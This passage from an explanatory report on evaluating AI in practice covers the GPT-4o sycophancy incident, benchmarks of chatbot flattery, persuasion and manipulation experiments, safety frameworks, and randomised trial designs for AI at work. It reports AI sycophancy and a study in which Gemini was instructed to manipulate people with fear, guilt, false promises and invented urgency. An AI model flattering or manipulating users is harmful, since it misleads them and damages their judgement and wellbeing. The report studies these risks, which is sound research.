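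OpenAI had tested the update on its standard sets of questions, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests focused mainly on harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy.

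Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results, and released the update because users had responded well. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked helpful alone but combined badly. One was a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes reward agreement, and OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It also found that the memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first statement, which said it had focused too much on short-term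 feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behaviour problems block a release even when the numbers look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and comment on them.

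This account comes from the company, which has an interest in presenting the failure as an honest mistake. But it is unflattering enough to be credible on the main point, that the tests looked good and the release was still a failure. The A/B test involved real users with their own questions, so an artificial setting was not the main problem. The test measured whether users liked the answers, which is a poor measure of whether the answers were good for them. A longer A/B test with the same measure might have missed the problem too.

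### Sycophancy since 2025

Newer models are less sycophantic in some tests, but the problem remains. In *Eudaimonia*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models with 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real conversations with ChatGPT. They checked the replies for nine kinds of undesirable social behaviour, including flattery, deferring to users who are wrong and presenting the chatbot as a substitute for human company. Grok 4.7, released in September 2026, failed 13.8 per cent of the checks, compared with 67.3 per cent for Grok 3, released 19 months earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6 per cent, only slightly fewer than a version from February. Across all 26 models, the failure rate for flattery was 54 per cent.

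The researchers chose messages that had made older models fail, so these rates do not show how often the models flatter people in ordinary use. The failure rates were higher in a separate set of conversations with two to five turns, but some increase is to be expected when a model has several replies in which it could fail. Because this is a model-only test, it also can't show how flattery affects the person receiving it.

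*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. By the end of the three weeks, people who talked to a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to turn to it for personal advice as to close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real social lives. When participants could choose between styles of reply, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, rather than because its advice was better. A company that trained its model on those choices would reward sycophancy.

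## How much do persuasion experiments tell us about persuasion outside them?

In a persuasion experiment, researchers tell a model which opinion to promote and measure how far people move towards it. But a chatbot that flatters people may sway them without anyone intending it to.

### The standard design

A participant rates her agreement with a statement, such as a proposal to raise a tax, from 0 to 100. She discusses it with a model instructed to persuade her, then rates it again. A control group answers the same questions without a persuasive conversation, to allow for the effect of answering twice. For example, if average agreement rises from 50 to 62 among people who talked to the model and from 50 to 52 in the control group, the model's effect is 10 points.

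In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used this design with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, and the August 2024 version by 8.6. Participants needed to complete only two exchanges to earn their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

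Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to argue with facts and evidence. This instruction produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. The same instruction also made the more persuasive models less accurate. Fact-checking software rated 62 per cent of the March 2025 model's claims as accurate under this instruction and 78 per cent under others. Giving the models information about the participant added less than half a point.

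The researchers contacted some participants again a month later and found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. This is good evidence that people weren't just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since few would keep that up for a month.

Like the average weight of advice, an average shift doesn't show how many people moved.

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

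*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade competitively or professionally. The AI was one of several models from 2024 to 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the political issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The best could win £1,000. Participants chatted by text and weren't told whether their partner was a person.

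| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The gap narrowed, but the debaters' improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

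Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how fast it writes. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the AI had to write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

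The experiment provides strong evidence about persuasion in typed conversation and much weaker evidence about persuasion in other kinds of conversation. At a common speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a debater could say about 240 words in the time it took her to type 54, so she might do much better face to face, though the AI could also speak. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, so canvassers couldn't use prepared paragraphs as they might in a real text campaign. But typed conversation is itself a realistic setting, since campaigns already send billions of text messages in each American election cycle.

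### Why a donation is better evidence than a rating

The same researchers then tested whether AI could persuade people to give money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity after a conversation. Compared with a control group that chatted about a neutral topic, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and Claude Opus 4.6 raised an extra 21.3 pence.

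A participant asked to rate her support for a charity can raise her rating to be polite or to please the researchers, because it costs her nothing. Donating, unlike rating, requires her to give up money she could have kept and to weigh the charity against her other uses for that money.

However, the donation was small and came from money the researchers had just given her. She made the decision minutes after the conversation, on the same website, without having to find her bank card. People might respond differently to a request for £20 a month from their wages. The experiment also can't show whether she gave less to charity elsewhere that week.

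In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

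The fading of persuasion over time matters less for single acts than for lasting opinions. Save the Children keeps the first donation even if the donor later changes their mind, and an election campaign needs a voter to stay persuaded only until polling day.

### Changing opinions and prompting action

If the methods that changed opinions most also prompted the most action, researchers could use opinion ratings, which are easier to collect, instead of measuring action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether they did in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, using 14,779 UK adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation.

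Conversations with models from 2025 and 2026 raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight in the second. Arguing with facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of the eight at winning signatures, though it still raised the share who signed by 16.2 points.

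With only 15 versions, the correlation is imprecise, and by a standard calculation the result is compatible with a true value as high as about 0.55. The eight strategies also differed by only 7.5 points in their effect on signing, which leaves little variation to predict. The two effects could therefore be related, but the experiments give researchers little reason to choose a persuasion method by its effect on ratings when they care about its effect on actions.

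Exploratory analyses offer a plausible explanation. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who had not already supported the petition, but the signatures it gained came mostly from people who had. A further check suggested that the upper limit of the rating scale did not fully explain why supporters' opinions changed less. Supporters may need a prompt to act on an opinion they already hold, and an experiment that records only ratings would largely miss the effect of that prompt.

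### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

Most of these experiments count any change of mind, however the model achieved it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) separate persuasion that gives people reasons and evidence from manipulation, which bypasses or undermines their reasoning. The Google DeepMind researchers measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

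The researchers recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India for tasks on public policy, investment or food supplements. Some participants read cards that favoured one option. Others discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 model with a hidden goal of promoting one option. For about half of this second group, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. For the rest, they instructed it not to deceive anyone. Participants could then back their choice with part of their bonus, for example by investing it or giving it to a campaign group. Participants learned afterwards that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

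In the policy conversations, another model checked each of Gemini's replies for eight tactics. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent when it did not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people strengthened or reversed their opinions, or agreed to sign a petition, though both were more effective than the cards.

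A version that used manipulative tactics more than three times as often was not detectably better at changing minds. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers assigned the versions at random. But the instructions may have changed the replies in other ways, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out a small one.

Akbulut and colleagues also looked at individual tactics. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely when it disparaged other people or encouraged doubt about the participant's surroundings. These correlations are hard to interpret because a model may appeal to guilt only after someone has resisted its other arguments. Appeals to guilt would then be correlated with failure even if they helped a little. The researchers also made many comparisons without adjusting for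 the number, so some of the correlations may be due to chance.

The other topics gave different results. In the investment task, instructions to manipulate made the model better at strengthening opinions people already held, but not at reversing them or getting people to risk their bonus. In the supplement task, the manipulative version reversed more opinions than the cards or the non-manipulative version, which was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions. The model was most effective overall on investment and least effective on health, where its safety training may have made it repetitive and the cards were unusually persuasive.

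Results also varied by country on every measure. Participants in India strengthened their opinions on policy and health less often than participants elsewhere, but they were more likely to act or commit money. A company that tested only British or American users, or recorded only opinions, would have missed this difference.

We can't yet tell from this study whether counts of tactics predict changed minds across topics, because the researchers checked for tactics only in the policy conversations. In those conversations, the link looks weak and depends on the tactic, so the counts can't yet serve as the easily measured proxy that Ibrahim and colleagues describe. Counts still matter to anyone who thinks that manipulating people wrongs them even when it fails.

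### From an experiment to a population

Experiments pay people to talk to the model, but a campaign has to find people and hold their attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) follows the political scientist John Zaller in treating persuasion as two steps, in which a voter must receive a message before she can accept it. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance.

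A simple calculation adds the missing step, along with the fading of the effect:

average effect on the population = shift in the experiment × share of people exposed × share of the shift that lasts

If a conversation moves opinions by 10 points, 5 per cent of people have one and 40 per cent of the shift lasts, the average effect is

10 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.2 points

The 40 per cent is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 after a month. Using about 14 per cent instead, the share that lasted for five to ten months in the later study, gives 0.07 points.

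The calculation assumes that the people a campaign reaches respond like the paid volunteers. They might respond less, because people who choose to talk to a party's chatbot probably agree with the party already. The calculation also assumes that they don't increase the effect by passing the arguments on to friends, and that no rival campaign persuades them of the opposite.

A fifth of a point on an opinion scale is negligible for most purposes. But if the 10 points were instead a rise in the share of people voting for a candidate, the same calculation would give two extra votes per 1,000 voters. In an election with 10 million voters, that would be 20,000 votes, enough to decide a very close race.

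In two experiments by Chen and colleagues with 10,417 Americans, chatbots running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates or real campaign advertisements. Chen and colleagues estimated that, including the cost of getting voters to engage, a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaign methods. They still judged advertisements much easier to use on a large scale.

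Newer models may have changed the first factor. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven of them on two issues and found that they shifted opinions more than campaign advertisements did. But it is the third experiment in a row to show that models persuade a captive audience, and it adds little to what is known about the audience a campaign would get.

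Exposure also varies more than persuasiveness. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that popular online content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, whereas the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. A campaign manager would therefore usually gain more from a wider audience than from a more persuasive chatbot.

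### Assistants that people use every day

How much to discount an experiment's results outside the lab depends on how people come across the AI. A personal assistant that people already use for email and shopping doesn't have to compete for their attention. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general chatbots each week. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite studies in which such conversations shifted political views, including one in which nobody had told the chatbot to persuade.

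Suppose half the population uses assistants that lean the same way on some issue. An ordinary conversation would probably move people less than one designed to persuade, perhaps by 5 points instead of 10. But daily use could keep reminding them of the arguments, so that 80 per cent of the shift lasts.

| | One conversation with a campaign's chatbot | An assistant in daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Shift among people exposed | 10 points | 5 points |
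| Share of people exposed | 5% | 50% |
| Share of the shift that lasts | 40% | 80% |
| Average effect on the population | 0.2 points | 2 points |

The average effect is ten times as large, even though each person's opinion initially shifts half as much. These numbers are invented, and an assistant that discusses politics only when asked might have almost no effect.

Repeated conversations could also increase the shift itself. Suppose someone has a persuasive conversation every month, each adds 10 points, and 40 per cent of the total remains a month later. The total just after each conversation would be 10 points, then 14, then 15.6, approaching 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 16.7. The real total should be lower, because people would probably get bored or have little further to move. No experiment described here has measured how persuasion accumulates over months, and Hackenburg and colleagues list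 it as a question for future research.

Rival campaigns can cancel out each other's influence, but a widely used assistant may have no rival in the same conversation. It could also favor one side without anyone intending it to. Anthropic's agents, for example, mostly chose the same analytical options without hidden instructions.

### How much nudges shrank in government

Researchers have measured how published experiments on nudges compare with the use of nudges on a large scale. A nudge is a small change in how someone presents a choice, such as a clearer letter or a reminder, that leaves all the options open. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudges in academic journals with 126 trials by two large American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for governments. The government trials covered about 23 million people.

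The average nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and by 1.4 points, about a sixth as much, in the government trials.

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the 7.3-point difference, or roughly 5 points, to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest came from differences in the nudges themselves, such as their subject and method, which leaves little to be explained by the move from research to ordinary administration.

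Small samples make selective publication worse because their results tend to be significant only when chance inflates them. Suppose a nudge has a true effect of 2 points, and a small trial's result is significant only if it measures an effect of at least 8. Most such trials will find nothing significant, and journals may never publish them. The few that get published will report at least 8 points, four times the true effect. The nudge units' complete records included trials whether or not their results were significant.

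This problem should affect the persuasion studies by Hackenburg and his colleagues less, because they had thousands of participants and the researchers registered their plans beforehand. Dividing their results by six would be a mistake. Smaller studies of AI persuasion deserve more suspicion, particularly if they report large effects. The exposure calculation applies to both, because even a large, honestly reported experiment can involve conversations that few people would otherwise have.

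### Persuasion in safety rules

AI companies and regulators have to decide whether to test models for persuasion before release. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need extra precautions. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough that one could reasonably expect severe harm on a large scale. The company's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro includes results from Akbulut and colleagues' method.

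Testing before release makes sense if the danger comes from the model itself. A company can compare each model with the last and, if the new one has started to manipulate people, fix it before millions use it. But the threshold is about large-scale harm, whereas the experiments compare a short conversation with a set of cards. To judge whether a model has crossed it, the company has to add its own assumptions about who will use the model, how often and for what.

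OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from 2023, listed persuasion among the risks it would track, and the company rated its o1 model a "medium" risk. Chen and colleagues criticised that rating because it rested mainly on people's judgements of how persuasive the model's messages were, which rarely match the messages' real effects. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

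The exposure calculation partly supports that decision. If reach matters more than skill, a company may learn more by looking for influence campaigns among its users than by measuring another 10-point shift in a survey. But investigators can act only after people have started using the model. They are also looking for bad actors, so they could miss an assistant that steers its users by accident.

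A company also can't monitor models that people run on their own computers. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. Using this method, a small, freely available model, Llama 3.1 8B, shifted people's views by about 9 points instead of about 6, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The second model was a version of GPT-4o, so this particular method did depend on OpenAI. If persuasive models are this easy to make, a strict release test at one company would do little to stop a determined campaign, though it could still protect that company's own users.

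The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, supports testing. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that make the most capable models agree to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. They therefore can't ignore manipulation, but their choice of test matters a great deal. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tests persuasion partly by having one model try to persuade another. This is practical to repeat for every new version, but simulated users were poor stand-ins for people in the medical and shopping studies described earlier, and it isn't safe to assume that they change their minds as voters do.

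The AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause such harm to volunteers, so their experiment measured small, harmless commitments. The experiment can show that a chatbot persuaded someone to stake part of a $1 bonus on a fictitious fund, but not whether the chatbot could persuade that person to move their pension.

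## How can a trial be built into real work?

Researchers can't risk volunteers' pensions, but pension advisers make recommendations about real pensions every day. If their firm already plans to give them an AI system, it can introduce the system in a way that lets it measure what the system changes. The firm has to decide what to randomize, and each option would let it answer a slightly different question.

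### What to randomise

The firm could randomise access. For each client, a computer decides by chance whether the adviser may use the system, and she then chooses whether to do so. The difference in outcomes between the two sets of clients is the effect of permission, which depends partly on how often advisers use the system. Suppose they use it for 60 per cent of the clients for whom it is allowed, and quietly use a similar chatbot for 10 per cent of the others. If permission adds 5 percentage points to the share of clients advised to stay in their present scheme, the average effect of use is 5 ÷ 0.50 = 10 points among the clients for whom permission changed whether the adviser used AI. This assumes that permission has no effect unless the adviser uses the system, and that it never puts her off using AI. The main threat to the trial is that some advisers will use AI when they shouldn't,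 and others will refuse to work without it.

Alternatively, the system could run on every client's file but display its advice for only a random half. Wang and Baiocchi point out that researchers can then record the hidden recommendations too. They can compare similar cases, for example by looking only at clients for whom the system recommended a transfer, whether or not the advice was displayed. The Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts worked this way. This design measures how displaying the advice affects a single case. The main threat to it is that advisers may apply what they learn from the displayed advice to the other files.

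In a random-direction trial, everyone gets advice, but chance decides which of two defensible options the system favours, as in Anthropic's experiment with analysts. Because everyone keeps the system, nobody has a reason to refuse. The design measures how far the system can steer people, but not what they would have done without it. It works only where the options are equally defensible. A pension firm might randomise which of two similar funds the system mentions first, but it couldn't randomise whether to recommend giving up a guaranteed income. If the advisers find out that the advice was chosen at random, they will probably discount it.

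The firm could also give the system to a random half of its advisers, or of its branches, to use with all their clients. This comes closest to showing what the firm wants to know: what happens when people have the system all the time. Advisers in the same branch will share tips, though, and an adviser without the system may ask a colleague to look something up. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the way such interference spreads. If advisers talk within branches but not between them, the firm should randomise branches. But it has far fewer branches than advisers, so chance may put most of the busy branches in one group.

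With a staggered introduction, every branch eventually gets the system, but in random order. Managers tend to find this easier to accept than a trial in which some branches never get it. Each month, researchers compare the branches that have the system with those still waiting. They have to compare within the same month, because otherwise a stock market crash halfway through the rollout would look like an effect of the system. Once the last branch starts, no branches are left to compare against, so the design can't measure effects that take longer than the rollout to appear.

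### Odd and even case numbers in Dane County

The Dane County bail trial randomised whether judges saw defendants' risk scores. A court clerk numbered the cases in sequence as they arrived. Staff calculated the scores for every case and, if the case number was even, gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. Only the clerk knew which number was coming next, so prosecutors couldn't time their charges to get or avoid a printout. Imai and colleagues assigned cases this way from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and planned to follow each defendant for two years.

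The judge chose between a signature bond, which asks only for a written promise to return to court, and cash bail. (Below, "released" means that the judge chose a signature bond. Some of these people stayed in jail for other reasons, and some people with cash bail paid it and went home.)

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues, PNAS, 2025) uses the trial to test whether the score improved the judge's decisions. It counts two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who then commits a new crime, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have committed no crime if released. Court records show only the first kind, because nobody sees how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes.

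The 2025 method doesn't have to assume that the case records captured everything relevant the judge knew, because it estimates only how much the score changes the number of mistakes, not how many there are. Let S be the share of defendants who would commit no new crime if released. Each of them either gets a signature bond, and the records show that no crime followed, or gets cash bail unnecessarily. So

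unnecessary bail = S − (released, no new crime)

Nobody knows S, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out of the difference:

change in unnecessary bail = (released, no new crime, without the score) − (released, no new crime, with the score)

This relies on defendants not knowing whether the judge had a score, so that the score can affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision.

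The counts that Imai and colleagues published in 2020 show how it works.

| | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Released, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Released, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

If S is 70 per cent, the judge required unnecessary bail in 17.6 per cent of cases without the score and 16.9 per cent with it. If S is 75 per cent, the figures are 22.6 and 21.9 per cent. Either way, the rate fell by 0.7 points. Releases followed by a new crime also fell, by 1.1 points, so the two kinds of mistake together fell by about 1.7 points.

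Chance could easily produce a fall of that size. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for the features of each case, found no significant change in either kind of mistake. They describe their estimates as relatively precise, but a rough calculation from the counts above gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 9 percentage points fewer mistakes to between 5 and 6 points more. The score is unlikely to have greatly changed the judge's decisions, but it could have made them meaningfully better or worse.

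### What the score changed

The judge followed the recommendation more often when shown the score, but did not make detectably fewer mistakes. In the counts from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9 per cent of cases without the score and 75.5 per cent with it. The overall rate of cash bail hardly moved because two shifts cancelled out, as the loan officer's reversals did. Where the score recommended release, the share of defendants who got cash bail fell from 14.9 to 11.4 per cent once the judge could see the recommendation. Where it recommended bail, the share rose from 43.3 to 51.6 per cent.

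The trial could not directly test whether the court would have done better to let the score decide, because no case went to the score alone. Where the score recommended release but the judge required bail, nobody knows what would have happened if the defendant had been released. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. They found that the score alone would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. The judge's decisions were clearly preferable if an unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. At lower ratios, the data don't show which was better. Llama 3, a 2024 language model that received the same information as the score, was also harsher than the judge.

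These results cover only about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. The method is also based only on what people would do if released. If someone would commit a crime whether or not the judge required bail, requiring it counts as correct even though it would not prevent the crime.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The researchers randomised defendants instead of hearings, so a person arrested twice stayed in the same group. The judges made this first decision from documents alone. The researchers obtained the same documents, which makes it more plausible that they could adjust for everything the judges knew.

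In Utah, the score raised the overall share of defendants whom judges released without bail from 18.3 per cent to 23.6 per cent. The judge in Dane County had been more lenient than the score and the Utah judges much harsher, and in both places decisions moved towards the score. The direction of its influence therefore seems to depend on how judges decide without it, so a court can't assume that another court's result will apply.

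### Why 9,347 patients can count as 4,900

Both court trials gave the same judge cases with and without the score, so a harsh ​judge was equally harsh in both groups. Researchers lose that advantage when they randomise workers instead of cases. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, each clinical officer either had the tool or didn't. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results because they depend on the same officer's skill and share a clinic and neighbourhood, so an officer's second patient adds less information than the first patient of another officer.

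The usual correction is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of cases per decision-maker. Here ρ (rho) is the similarity of one decision-maker's cases, measured as the share of all variation in outcomes that lies between decision-makers. (It has nothing to do with the ρ in Raji and Liu's model.) If ρ is 0, every patient counts in full. If ρ is 1, all of an officer's patients have the same outcome, and 91 of them reveal no more than one would.

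The trial's main analysis included 9,347 patients and 103 officers, or about 91 patients per officer. If ρ is 0.01, meaning that 1 per cent of the variation lies between officers, the design effect is 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9. The 9,347 patients then provide as much information as about 4,900 independent patients (9,347 ÷ 1.9). If ρ were 0.05, the equivalent number would be about 1,700.

Recruiting more patients per officer helps much less than recruiting more officers. With ρ at 0.01, doubling the number of patients per officer would raise the effective sample size from 4,900 to only about 6,700, whereas doubling the number of officers would raise it to about 9,800. With 103 officers, it could never exceed 103 ÷ 0.01 = 10,300, however many patients they saw.

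### Rare outcomes

Trials also need many more cases when the outcome is rare, for example to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a system prevents a quarter of bad outcomes.

| Bad outcomes without the system | Bad outcomes with it | Independent cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | about 350 |
| 2% | 1.5% | about 10,800 |
| 0.2% | 0.15% | about 110,000 |

This is because nearly all the information comes from the bad outcomes. In the last two rows, the trial needs about 380 bad outcomes in total and must run until they have happened. The design effect of 1.9 raises the 10,800 to about 20,500.

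In the Dane County trial, new violent crime followed only 109 of the 1,891 cases, 49 without the score and 60 with it. Violent crime is probably what the public fears most from a wrong release, but a trial of that size would probably detect an effect on it only if the score cut such crime by about half.

Researchers can instead measure an earlier, more common event, such as whether the doctor prescribes the right drug. This requires far fewer cases, but they then have to assume that better decisions lead to better outcomes. In the Kenyan trial, the officers' notes improved but the effect on patients remained uncertain.

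### Developers who refused to work without AI

METR (2026) shows how refusal can undermine a trial that randomises access. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) or Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

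Before the trial, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. So for work that would take 100 minutes without AI, they thought they had needed 80, when on average they had needed 119. According to Fortune, the result surprised the researchers as well. The trial covered only 16 people, using tools that developers have since replaced, so it is weak evidence of how fast AI makes developers now, and better evidence that an employer can't find out by asking them.

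METR began a second study in August 2025, with 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and newer tools such as Claude Code and Codex. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial took 18 per cent less time when they could use AI (from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The 47 new developers took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because of which people and tasks are missing. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20.

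A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers choose which tasks to submit. Suppose AI saves 10 per cent of the time on six tasks and 80 per cent on four others, and all ten would take equally long without it. The average saving is 38 per cent. If a developer submits only the first six, the trial will measure 10 per cent, even with perfect randomisation and honest records.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably explains some of the reluctance. It thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit, and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. But that belief rests partly on conversations with developers, whose impressions had proved unreliable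 in the first trial.

None of the alternatives that METR lists solves every problem. Researchers could randomly assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. Developers could then no longer hold back individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise. Giving everyone the same tasks would also prevent selection, but would make the work less realistic. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade people to give up AI for a few days, but that is too short to show how they would work if they had to do without it. If nobody will accept a condition without AI, researchers can still randomise which version of the AI people get. This measures the difference between the versions, but not what people would do without AI.

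### What practitioners and guidelines recommend

Other researchers have had similar trouble. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of how much language models improve human performance. The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them mainly about biology. Interviewees described models that changed partway through a study and control groups that could easily get hold of a chatbot. They also found it hard to define a condition "without AI" because so much ordinary software now includes it. Their suggested remedies included fixed versions of the model, closer control of contact between groups, and phased rollouts.

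The sample of interviewees is small, and only one worked at an AI company, so the interviews may miss problems that arise inside companies. But the studies themselves were also small, with a median of 110 participants, and no choice of design can fix that. With 55 in each group, a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement only if it is very large, for example from 50 per cent success to 75. Smaller effects, which may still matter a great deal across a profession, will usually be "not significant".

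*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter p-value threshold for new causal claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. To detect the same effect, a trial then needs about 70 per cent more participants, or 93 per group in the example instead of 55. The stricter threshold is a sensible protection against false discoveries, especially when companies or governments will act on the result. The guidelines also recommend reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals, which are more useful to a hospital that has to make a decision either way.

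### Staging the evidence as drug trials do

Wyatt's advice to run a cheap test before a large trial can be extended to several stages, as in drug development. Drug companies first check that a drug is safe in a small group, then look for signs that it works in a larger group, and only then run a large randomised trial. After approval, they keep watching for rare harms. An AI system at work could be tested in similar stages.

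| Stage | What it tests | A reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Past or invented cases, first without users and then with them | Whether the advice is accurate and people can use it | Users decide no better with it |
| Running the system at work without showing its advice | How often it would catch something that staff miss | Staff already catch nearly all of it |
| Small randomised trial | Whether staff look at the advice and change their decisions | They ignore it, or follow it when it is wrong |
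| Large randomised trial | Whether outcomes improve | Outcomes get worse, or improve too little to justify the cost |
| Monitoring after adoption | Whether the benefit lasts | The benefit fades, or new harms appear |

Running the system silently is probably the most neglected of these stages. If the Copenhagen researchers had done this first, they would have learned that dispatchers already recognised most of the cardiac arrests the software flagged. They could then have planned a larger trial or chosen a different use for the software.

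The comparison with drugs has limits, because a supplier may rewrite an AI system's instructions or replace its model between stages, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same. A useful system can also fail an early stage, because volunteers with an hour's practice may not benefit from a tool that would help experienced staff.

### When the model changes before the trial ends

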